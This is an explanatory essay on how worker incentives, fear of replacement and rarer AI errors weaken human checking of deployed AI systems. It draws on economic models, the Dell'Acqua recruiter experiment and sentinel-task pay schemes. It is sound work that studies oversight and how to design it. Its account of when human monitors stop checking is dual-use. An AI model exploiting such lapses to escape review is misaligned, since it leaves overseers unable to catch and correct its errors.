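# How worker incentives and fear of replacement affect the oversight and correction of deployed AI systems

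## What workers do when an AI system is deployed

Organizations that deploy AI systems usually rely on their employees to notice and correct the systems' mistakes. For example, a radiologist rechecks scans that software has flagged, and a recruiter reviews applicants whom a program has scored. This is usually called human oversight, which means that people monitor a deployed AI system and can stop it, change what it does or report it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the EU's AI Act requires this oversight for high-risk systems, and that many people now see it as perhaps the final safeguard against the risks of AI.

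How well employees check and correct an AI system depends on their skill, their time and the design of the software, but also on what they stand to gain or lose. Checking takes time that they could spend on the next case, and an employee who helps improve the system may wonder whether it will be doing their job in two years.

In a hypothetical case, an insurer installs an AI system that reads claim files and drafts a decision and a customer letter for each one. An experienced claims employee reviews the drafts before they go out. She can approve, edit or replace each draft, and the software logs every edit. Her manager sees how many claims she closes in a day and how often she changes a draft. The insurer may also use the logged edits to train the next version of the system.

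### Five acts and the people who perform them

The reviewer *uses* the system when she takes its summary of a file as her starting point or sends out its letter under her own name. She *checks* an output when she makes an effort to find out whether that particular output is right, for example by opening the repair estimate or rereading the exclusions in the policy. She can use an output without checking it. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score, without weighing up the application.

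She *overrides* the system when she replaces its decision with a different one. She can do this too without checking, on a hunch or because she dislikes the software, and when she does check carefully, she often finds that the draft was right and leaves it alone. She *reports* a failure when she tells someone with power over the system that it keeps making the same kind of mistake, for example that it refuses burst-pipe claims whenever the plumber's invoice arrives as a photograph. Unlike an override, which corrects one customer's claim, a report may prevent the same mistake in all later claims.

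She can also *supply corrections that the system learns from*, such as labelled examples, written rules or explanations of why a draft was wrong. "Correction" covers both fixing a wrong output and giving information that changes how the system behaves later. The two are hard to separate at this insurer because the company may train on her logged edits, so each override could also change the system's later behaviour, whether or not she intends it to.

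In a small firm, one person may do all of this. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a set of roles that an individual can combine. In their example, a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool, overrides a wrong finding and tells others about the recurring error. Larger organizations divide the work. In the same hospital, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, a clinical safety officer watches for drift (a gradual change in how the model performs), and developers retrain the model. Dedicated reviewers are typically experts in the underlying work, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), though organizations train some reviewers specifically to spot AI failures.

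Data annotators, who label examples for training, often work for outside firms. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes subcontracted workers who have seconds to review each social media post flagged by automated filters and who help train those filters. Managers decide how much other workers can check and override a system. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's employment service had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. According to the same paper, some local managers, fearing scrutiny from their superiors, discouraged or forbade overrides.

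### What effective oversight requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks effectively, and EDPS, Faas and colleagues, and Gaube and colleagues all build on them. *Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference, so the reviewer's button must actually stop the letter. *Epistemic access* means that she knows enough about the situation, including what is going wrong and what would help. *Self-control* means that she can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job too dull to hold anyone's attention. *Fitting intentions* means that her intentions suit the role, in that she wants to reduce the risks and gives due regard to the interests of everyone the decision affects.

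All four conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so someone can be fully responsible for a bad decision without having tried to prevent it. This section is about the fourth condition, fitting intentions, and what shapes them.

EDPS illustrates this with Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent a debt notice when the figures differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override them, at least in theory, but performance targets put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Lack of motive was probably not the only problem, because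 volume targets also leave employees less time to understand each file.

Workers can also lack fitting intentions when they obey their employer. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, on AI recommendations in hiring and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A claims reviewer whose employer wants fewer payouts may therefore do what the employer wants and still lack fitting intentions toward claimants. Conversely, an employer may want every error caught but employ people who have little reason to catch them.

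Sterz and colleagues list training, conscientiousness, motivation and good job design among the things that help overseers have intentions that fit their role, and exhaustion and conflicting duties among those that hinder this. The list is only a set of examples, and it has no separate entry for pay or job security. Faas and colleagues consider motivation and the design of oversight work overlooked topics. In their workshops, specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this both ineffective and frustrating. Four workshops are too few to show how common this reaction is, and they do not show what the same people would do if their pay or jobs were at stake.

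### Where the employee's interest departs from the employer's

Suppose the insurer wants correct decisions at low cost. The reviewer's interests can then differ from the insurer's in each of the five acts.

| Act | What the insurer gains | What the reviewer may gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Using the system | More claims closed per day | Easier work and a better daily count, but less practice in judging claims |
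| Checking a draft | Fewer wrong payments and refusals | Lost minutes, often with no error to show for them |
| Overriding a draft | A right decision in place of a wrong one | A log entry that she may have to justify, or a sign that the company still needs her |
| Reporting a failure | A repair that reaches every later claim | Extra work, and perhaps a name as a complainer |
| Supplying corrections | A system that needs less review | A better tool to work with, and possibly less need for her |

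The right-hand column lists possibilities that follow from the design of this workplace. Only evidence from real workplaces can show how strong they are. The *private return to checking* is what the reviewer herself gains from a check, as opposed to what the insurer gains. She may gain nothing from catching an error that would have cost the insurer thousands.

Economists call this a principal-agent relationship. The reviewer (the agent) works on behalf of the insurer (the principal) but has her own interests. The insurer cannot fully observe her effort, so it has to choose pay, rules and monitoring that give her a reason to do what it wants.

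Her expectations about the future are part of the same calculation. *Job insecurity* is worry about whether one's employment, or the features of it that one values, will continue. *Perceived replacement* is the belief that AI will take over one's job or its main tasks. A worker can have one without the other. The reviewer may be certain that software will decide all routine claims within three years and still feel safe because she retires in two. She may also think the system is hopeless but worry about her job because the company is about to merge with a rival. The distinction matters most for teaching the system, because believing that the software will take her job gives her a reason to care what it learns from her edits, while fear of a merger gives her no particular reason to care.

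### Why an override rate does not measure oversight

An insurer can easily judge its reviewer by the share of drafts she changes, but that measure is flawed, and explaining why requires two more terms. *Overreliance* is accepting AI output that one should have rejected, and *underreliance* is rejecting output that one should have accepted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses essentially these definitions. Parasuraman and Riley called them misuse and disuse in 1997, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

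That paper also treats overreliance as typically unintentional, caused by misplaced trust or expectations. This describes a user who overestimates the software better than it describes a reviewer who approves drafts unread because her count is low this week, and who may judge the software accurately. When she accepts a wrong draft, it is still overreliance, since the customer receives the same letter. Research on overreliance has mostly not studied reviewers like her. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 recruited novices, whose careers presumably did not depend on their answers.

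Both terms depend on whether the output was right, which an override rate does not measure. Suppose that 10 of 200 drafts are wrong and that three reviewers each override 10 drafts, a rate of 5 percent. The first corrects all 10 wrong drafts. The second spoils 10 correct drafts and misses every wrong one, so 20 customers get a wrong decision instead of the 10 who would have with the software alone. The third corrects five errors and introduces five, which leaves the total at 10.

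Overrides in real institutions are similarly mixed. *Man and machine* (2026) surveys research showing that judges often overrule algorithmic advice, but only some of them outperform the algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, gives reasons to expect both good and bad overrides. Staff can draw on current information about a case that the algorithm lacks, but people often misjudge when to defer to the algorithm.

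Overseers' motives also make the override rate harder to interpret. Sterz and colleagues mention that some overseers may overwrite outputs to feel "needed", while others may leave a bad output alone because an override means filing a report. A low rate can also come from haste. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that review under pressure for throughput turns into rubber-stamping. The rate also depends on the quality of the system. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) offers override frequency as a possible performance indicator for oversight, alongside the rate of error detection, but also treats a frequent need for intervention as a sign of deficient design. If a reviewer's override rate halves after an update, the model may have improved, or the reviewer may have stopped reading its outputs.

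The same people can look more watchful on one measure and less watchful on another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though neither rate shows whether people stepped in at the right moments.

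Better evidence requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe studies in which researchers assess whether overseers monitoring a system for a set period detect faulty outputs and override them accurately. Such tests are expensive, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spend and a qualitative review of cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds an audit of a sample of cases in which the human agreed with the system. That audit would matter a great deal at the insurer, because the log shows no edit when a reviewer approves a wrong draft.

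## Why checking pays less as AI errors become rare

As the AI system improves, the claims reviewer finds errors in fewer of the drafts she checks. Several economic models describe how quickly her incentive to check weakens, and a few experiments have tested whether people behave as the models predict.

### The checking condition

Suppose that the insurer pays the reviewer an amount R for each claim that goes out with the right decision, and nothing for a wrong one. Let p be the share of the AI's drafts that are wrong, q the chance that a check catches and corrects an error, and c the cost of a check to her in time and effort. If she approves a draft unread, she earns R with probability 1 − p. If she checks it first, she earns R with probability 1 − p + pq but bears the cost c. Her private return to checking is the difference, pqR − c, so she checks only if

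p × q × R > c.

If a check costs her $1 and catches 80 percent of errors, then with R at $25, checking pays only when more than 5 percent of drafts are wrong. At an error rate of 1 percent, R has to exceed $125, and at 0.1 percent, $1,250. The insurer also owes her R on nearly every claim, because she earns as much for a draft the AI got right as for an error she caught.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Pay per correct claim at which checking breaks even | Errors caught in 1,000 claims | Expected pay for 1,000 claims | Pay per error caught |
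|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | 80 | $12,250 | $153 |
| 5% | $25 | 40 | $24,750 | $619 |
| 1% | $125 | 8 | $124,750 | $15,594 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | 0.8 | $1,249,750 | $1,562,188 |

In every row, checking costs the reviewer $1,000 in effort. When the error rate falls tenfold, the pay she needs rises tenfold and she catches a tenth as many errors, so the insurer pays about a hundred times as much per error caught.

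Few claims employees work under such a contract. For a salaried reviewer, R is whatever she gains when her decisions turn out right, such as a bonus or a better chance of promotion. If she gains nothing, R is zero and her pay gives her no reason to check, whatever the error rate.

The insurer may still want the check. If a wrong decision costs it $5,000, one draft in a thousand is wrong, and a check catches 80% of errors, each check prevents an average loss of $4 for $1 of effort. But a reviewer with a personal stake of $25 in the decision gains an average of only 2 cents from checking.

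*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives a similar condition for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the task alone. Solving the task is worthwhile only if the person's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of the effort divided by the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. If the effort costs $1 and a right answer pays $25 more than a wrong one, the person must be more than 4 percentage points more accurate than the AI. Someone who would be right 90 percent of the time therefore does best to accept answers from an AI that is right 87 percent of the time, so people can overrely on an AI even when they don't overestimate its accuracy.

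### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. A person and an AI might do the best work together, but paying the person enough to stay attentive can become so expensive that the firm prefers another arrangement. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, a rational manager might instead limit or delay the use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

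With the numbers above, an insurer can do better by choosing the less reliable system. This example assumes that a wrong decision costs the insurer $12,000 and leaves aside any base wage. If the system errs on 1 percent of claims, mistakes on 1,000 unchecked claims cost $120,000. Paying for checking brings the total to about $149,000, made up of about $125,000 in pay and $24,000 for the two errors that remain. If the system errs twice as often, the insurer needs to pay only $62.50 per correct claim, and the total, including the four errors that remain, is about $110,000.

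Checking for rare errors can still be worthwhile if the reviewer can tell where they are likely to be. Suppose the 1 percent of drafts that are wrong all fall among the tenth of claims with photographed invoices. One in ten of those drafts is then wrong, and a reward of $12.50 is enough for her to break even by checking them. She can approve the rest unread. *Knowledge at Wharton* accordingly recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over uniformly reliable ones. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarizes a discussion in which Cachon described knowing when to trust the AI as a third skill, separate from reviewing its output and fixing it.

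### Incentive collapse under other pay rules

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) examines how far an employer can escape the problem with a better pay rule. In its model, the worker chooses an effort level e that the employer cannot observe. The AI is wrong with probability p, and the worker catches and corrects an error with probability q(e), so the final output is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). More effort catches more errors, but each additional unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last and raises the chance of catching an error by no more than the last did. The worker knows the pay rule and the AI's error rate, and pay cannot be negative.

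Their first theorem covers a worker who is indifferent to risk and whose pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs. To sustain any given level of effort, the expected payment per task must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the effort level. As in the table, extra effort raises accuracy by only p times the extra chance of catching an error, so the reward for accuracy has to grow in proportion to 1/p. Yin and colleagues treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of this theorem.

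The second theorem covers every rule under which pay depends only on chance and on which outputs were correct, and never falls when more outputs are correct. These rules include random spot checks, bonuses based on overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other workers. For a risk-neutral worker, the minimum expected payment is C × log(1/p), where p is the error rate. This still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but far more slowly than 1/p. When the error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, 1/p grows tenfold and log(1/p) grows by half. A worker who dislikes risk needs a larger payment, and one that rises faster, because each extra dollar adds less to her satisfaction.

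These results depend on the assumption that pay cannot fall below zero. If the insurer could charge the reviewer $125 for each wrong letter, it could give her the same incentive to check at a 1 percent error rate for a wage of about $1.25 per claim. That wage would cover her effort and the 25 cents per claim she should expect to lose in penalties. Employers can rarely collect such sums from employees, so the assumption is reasonable for pay. It may be less reasonable for other penalties, such as blame.

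The proof of the logarithmic bound also assumes that a single pay rule must sustain effort at every possible error rate. An insurer that knows its error rate could design a rule for that rate alone, such as a bonus paid only when all 100 claims in a batch are correct. At a 1 percent error rate, the chance of a perfect batch is about 37 percent if the reviewer checks nothing and 82 percent if she checks everything. A bonus of just over $221 is enough to justify the $100 of effort she spends checking the batch. The expected cost is about $1.81 per claim, compared with nearly $125 under pay per correct claim.

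This solution works only if the insurer can establish the right decision for every claim in the batch and the reviewer will tolerate losing the whole bonus over one mistake. If she learns of a mistake halfway through, she has no further reason to check. The batch also has to grow as the AI improves, to about 1,000 claims at a 0.1 percent error rate. If the batch size is fixed, the required bonus again grows without limit. Yin and colleagues instead propose planting sentinel tasks (cases with a known AI error) among the ordinary ones, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI errs by itself.

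### An experiment with 181 recruiters

The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), predates today's AI systems. The paper begins with a model of a recruiter who sees an AI's signal about a candidate and either acts on it or makes an effort to find out the truth. The recruiter investigates only when the signal leaves enough doubt. For example, if the effort is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a correct decision, the recruiter investigates when the candidate's chance of being good, given the signal, is between 10 and 90 percent, and otherwise follows the AI.

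The recruiter in this model investigates every candidate when the AI is useless and nobody when it is perfect, and makes no mistakes in either case. In between, some signals are strong enough to stop the recruiter from investigating but are still sometimes wrong. The recruiter's accuracy therefore falls at first as the AI improves and rises again later. This result depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua also shows that under this assumption people who underestimate the AI make better decisions, since extra effort can never hurt. He notes that the model leaves out cases in which overconfident people overrule a more accurate AI.

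For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform and asked each to review 44 résumés for a software engineering job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

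Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI whose recommendations were about 75 percent, about 85 percent or almost always correct. Those with an AI were told how accurate it was. Everyone judged the first four résumés unaided. For the next eight, those with an AI saw its recommendations and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 résumés, for which nobody received feedback. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 evaluations.

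| AI recommendations | Recruiters' accuracy | Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% correct | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% correct | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Almost always correct | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The figures for the groups with AI are the average for the group without it plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85 percent AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also followed their AI's advice less often, in roughly 53 percent of cases compared with 74 percent.

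The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise about half the time if there were no real difference (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer in the score that accounts for the recruiters' stated confidence (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a retrospective on the study, calls the results "clear and striking", which describes the time data better than the accuracy data.

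The time recruiters spent on each résumé is also weaker evidence of "falling asleep" than the paper's title suggests. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent only 1.4 seconds less per résumé than recruiters with no AI, which is within the margin of error, and they opened about as many sections of each résumé. The clearest difference was that recruiters with the 75 percent AI worked longer than everyone else. In Dell'Acqua's model, by contrast, people work hardest when the AI gives them no information. A warning that the AI is often wrong may prompt people to compare its advice with their own judgment, which takes longer than judging alone.

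The weaker AI mainly helped experienced recruiters. It raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points among those who said they had considerable recruiting experience, compared with 0.4 points among the others. The almost perfect AI helped the experienced group less than the others, raising accuracy by 10.9 points compared with 16.8. Dell'Acqua attributes this pattern to experienced recruiters departing from the AI's advice more often, which helps when the AI is poor and hurts when it is excellent. This is plausible, but the estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise, and the recruiters rated their own experience after finishing the task.

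Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. The better AI alone was right 85 percent of the time, but recruiters who used it were right about 74 percent of the time, so their interventions made the decisions worse. Collins would therefore take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. He also notes that the descriptions of the two systems differed in more than the accuracy figure. One system was described as having performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the other as having performed "well" with "some mistakes". Any of these words could have caused the difference in behaviour. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the result on time.

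A later experiment comes closer to the checking condition because it looks at how people respond to the AI's confidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people checked facts with the help of AI predictions and put in less effort when the AI was confident. Even so, they gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

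### Workers who choose how much to delegate

In the checking condition, the AI has already produced a draft and the worker decides only whether to examine it. Workers can often also decide whether to use the AI at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to the AI without checking the result, or give it to the AI and verify the result. Workers in the model differ in how well they catch AI errors and how burdensome they find the task.

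The paper's illustrative figures show how a better AI can lead to worse work. A worker succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand, and success is worth 14 units more to her than failure. The task takes her 1.8 units of effort, and she is too poor at catching errors for checking the AI's work to be worthwhile. If the AI succeeds 60 percent of the time, she loses 2.1 units in expected results by handing over the task, which is more than the effort she saves, so she does it herself. If the AI improves to 65 percent, she loses only 1.4 units, so she hands the task over and the success rate drops from 75 to 65 percent. She is better off, but her employer, for whom success is worth 26 units more than failure, is worse off. Workers who are good at catching errors can produce better results with the same AI.

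In this model, a small change in the AI or in the worker's ability can cause a sudden switch from manual work to unchecked delegation. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why oversight sometimes fails abruptly. The switch is sudden because they assume that the gains from delegating are proportional to the share of work delegated, so it is best to delegate everything or nothing. When they add a cost that rises more steeply as workers delegate more, the change becomes gradual, but weak verifiers still delegate too much.

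Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in about 45 percent of cases and took 173 seconds per case. With the AI, the clinician took 117 seconds per case and matched the experts in about 40 percent. This resembles the pattern in the model, but the drop is only two cases, and Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a test. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) similarly conclude from theory that more AI assistance can lower productivity when the AI is unreliable or when using it changes how people's skills develop.

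### Workers who misjudge the AI

The reviewer decides whether to check based on what she believes the error rate is, and she may be wrong. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong but she thinks only 1 percent are, she will not check, even though a $25 reward should be more than enough to make checking pay at the true rate.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models how misjudging an AI's ability changes the effect of improving it. A worker divides a fixed number of hours between setting up projects and reviewing the AI's output. More review means fewer mistakes per project but also fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a more capable AI always increases the number of successful projects. If the worker overestimates it, a more capable AI can reduce that number, because the worker cuts back on review by more than the improvement justifies.

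For example, suppose a worker has 1,000 units of time, each project takes 9 units to set up, and one unit of review catches 63 percent of the AI's errors. The AI fails on half of projects, but the worker thinks it fails on a quarter. She reviews each project for about one unit of time and completes 100 projects, of which 82 succeed. The firm then installs a better model that fails on 32 percent of projects, but she thinks it fails on 10 percent. She stops reviewing and completes 111 projects, of which only 76 succeed. If she had known the true failure rates, her successes would have risen from 85 to 89.

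Underestimating the AI does less damage in this model. The worker reviews too much, but output still rises as the AI improves, though more slowly. The extra review can even benefit the firm when it pays for each use of the AI, because a worker who reviews more starts fewer projects. Huang and colleagues find a similar asymmetry in their model, where overestimating the AI worsens excessive delegation, while underestimating it leads to more manual work and reduces both gains and losses.

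Experience may not correct these beliefs. Qi and Wang note that an AI's performance varies from task to task and that new versions arrive before people have learned the weaknesses of the old ones. At the insurer, a reviewer who has stopped checking stops finding errors. She may learn of a wrong refusal only if the customer complains, and until then the lack of recorded errors makes the AI look more accurate than it is.

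### Pride, blame and enjoyment

People also have reasons besides pay to check an AI's work. A reviewer may take pride in her decisions, fear blame for a mistake or enjoy working through a difficult file. Whether these motives last as the AI improves depends on what she cares about.

Suppose she would give up $100 to spare a customer a wrong decision. A check is then worth $8 to her when one draft in ten is wrong, but only 8 cents when one in a thousand is. She cares about customers as much as before, but each check is much less likely to help one of them. Fear of blame shrinks in the same way if people blame her only for errors that get through. Both motives add to R in the checking condition.

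If she instead takes pride in having read every file, her motive does not depend on finding errors. This pride lowers c, and if it is strong enough, she checks at any error rate. Enjoying the work has the same effect. Gans, in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, models workers who voluntarily spend unpaid time on tasks they like. But workers may not enjoy checking AI output. The specialists in the workshops of Faas and colleagues found it frustrating, and a claims reviewer may have most enjoyed the investigating and deciding that the AI now does first.

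*Knowledge at Wharton* states that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This claim comes from a model in which attention responds to pay, not from a measurement of how strong norms are. Dell'Acqua's experiment gives some reason to doubt it, at least over one hour of work. The bonus averaged at most 63 cents per scored résumé. If it rose evenly with accuracy, checking an AI that was right more than 99 percent of the time would have earned a recruiter less than a cent per résumé. Yet recruiters with that AI spent almost as long on each résumé as those with no AI, and rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations. They may have felt that they owed the client an honest hour of work, or they may have doubted the accuracy figure. In either case, the experiment does not show what they would do after months of reviewing AI output that was nearly always right.

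### When less checking is the right response

Less checking is not always a failure of oversight. If the insurer could simply order checks at their cost of $1, it should do so only when a wrong decision costs more than c/(pq). At an error rate of 1 percent this is $125. A mistake over a $60 windscreen repair may cost less than that, and the reviewer who approves the draft unread is doing what a sensible employer would want. (The calculation should include what the mistake costs the customer. An insurer may leave this out, particularly since a wrong refusal saves it money when nobody appeals.)

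Checks can also introduce errors, which the basic condition ignores. Let h be the chance that a reviewer who checks a correct draft makes it wrong. The net gain in accuracy from a check is then pq − (1 − p)h. If she catches 80 percent of errors but spoils 1 percent of correct drafts, checking lowers accuracy whenever fewer than about 1.2 percent of drafts are wrong, even if it takes no time or effort. Something like this happened to the recruiters with the 85 percent AI. Radiologists have shown a related problem. Wharton Human AI Research describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators in which an AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, but those who could use it did no better on average than those who could not.

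Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their fact-checking experiment that the best policy is to let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and have people decide the rest with the AI's prediction in view, although showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work. This policy also gives reviewers a better reason to check, because errors are more common among the cases they receive. The policy depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, since nobody looks at the cases in which it is confident and wrong. It also leaves people with fewer cases to practise on, and *The Institutional Window* (2026) derives a result in which a more reliable AI increases the share of cases people must work through themselves to keep their skills.

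Which claims need a reviewer depends on the cost of a mistake as well as the AI's confidence, and that cost varies widely. If wrongly refusing a house-fire claim costs the full $200,000 claimed, a $1 check is worthwhile even if only one such draft in 100,000 is wrong. But if the insurer pays the reviewer $25 for each correct decision, she gains no more from checking that refusal than from checking a windscreen claim with the same chance of error.

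## Paying workers to check

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* advises companies that need oversight to reward it explicitly, which leaves open what they should pay for. Paying per correct claim leads to incentive collapse because the reviewer earns nearly all of that pay on drafts the AI got right. An employer could instead pay her for catching planted errors, for deciding without the AI, or for catching genuine errors. The law can also make someone pay for the errors that get through.

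### Sentinel tasks

Suppose the insurer tells the claims reviewer that 4 percent of the drafts in her queue contain a known error, and that she will earn a bonus for each of these sentinel tasks she corrects. She cannot tell which drafts they are, so she has the same reason to check every draft. If a check costs her $1 in effort and catches 80 percent of errors, each check has a 3.2 percent chance of earning the bonus, so a bonus just above $31.25 makes checking worth her effort. The expected payment is about $1 per draft, even if the AI errs on only one draft in a million.

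Yin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The employer turns each task into a sentinel with probability ρ, makes the AI give a wrong answer on it, and pays a bonus b if the worker's final answer is right. The worker knows ρ and b but has to choose an effort level e before learning which tasks are sentinels. At the best effort level for the worker,

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e).

Here μ(b) is the value the worker places on the bonus, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is the burden of that extra effort on the worker. The AI's own error rate does not appear in the equation because the bonus depends only on tasks where the employer has ensured that the AI is wrong.

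Firms that buy data labels have long tested workers with "gold" questions, which have known answers. These do not solve the problem by themselves, because the AI usually gets an ordinary gold question right, so a worker who copies its answer usually passes. The theorem on incentive collapse also covers this kind of test.

Rare errors are also expensive to catch with sentinels. If 40 of 1,000 drafts are sentinels and 1 percent of the rest are wrong, the reviewer catches about eight genuine errors and earns about $1,000 in bonuses, or $130 per genuine error. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the cost rises to about $1,300 per genuine error. This is far below the $1.56 million under pay per correct claim, but it is worth paying only if a mistake costs more than $1,300.

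Yin and colleagues describe two main ways to make sentinels. The insurer can alter the AI's output, for example by changing a date so that a valid policy seems to have lapsed, or it can reuse AI drafts that a person once had to correct. Altered drafts are easy to produce in bulk, but their errors may not resemble the AI's own. Old mistakes are realistic, but the insurer needs a stock of them, and the AI makes fewer new ones as it improves. Errors in amounts need particular care, because a diligent reviewer may reasonably let a $20 overstatement of a repair bill pass and may notice a $20,000 one without checking anything.

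If the reviewer can recognize every sentinel at a glance, she can correct those, collect the bonuses and approve the rest unread. If she can recognize only some of them, the incentive to check is weaker but still exists. For example, if half of the sentinels are obvious, about 2 percent of the remaining drafts are sentinels, and the bonus has to rise to about $61. The insurer also pays that bonus for the obvious ones, so the expected cost per draft rises from $1 to about $2.20. Yin and colleagues add that recognition matters less when finding an error takes much more work than fixing it. In proofreading, for example, an error that is unusually easy to fix still gives people a reason to read the text.

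Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated workers, who labelled data from a survey about the 2020 US election in one simulation and protein data in another. Sentinel pay, combined with a rule for choosing which items to label, gave estimates as precise as the alternatives did for about 80 percent less money with the survey data and 70 percent less with the protein data. It still did better when the workers thought ordinary items were somewhat less likely to be sentinels, and when they made only a quarter to three-quarters of the effort the employer had predicted. But all the simulated workers responded to bonuses broadly as the theory assumes, and real employees may not.

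In the model, workers choose only how hard to look for errors. A real reviewer could also override drafts without looking. If the only possible decisions are to pay or refuse a claim, she can correct every sentinel by reversing every draft. This earns her $1.25 per draft for almost no effort and gives nearly every customer the wrong decision. The insurer could prevent this by planting an equal number of drafts that it knows to be right and deducting $31.25 from her accumulated bonuses whenever she changes one, so that reversing everything would earn her nothing.

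Sentinels can also keep her checking drafts after the AI has become so accurate that she spoils more of them than she corrects. The checks the insurer pays for would then make its decisions worse.

### Planted threats at airports

Airport security is a precedent for using sentinels with real employees, although the screeners examine X-ray images, not an AI's decisions. Threat image projection software adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener is supposed to spot it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that people miss more threats when threats are rare. The planted images make threats appear more often and give screeners regular feedback on their performance.

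Airports use the results to identify weak performers. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes a similar rule for American screeners in 2016. Managers had to review scores every month and send anyone below a target for remedial training. Neither source describes a bonus for catching planted threats. A screener safely above the minimum therefore gains little under these rules from catching more planted threats, whereas the reviewer in the insurance example earns something for each additional catch.

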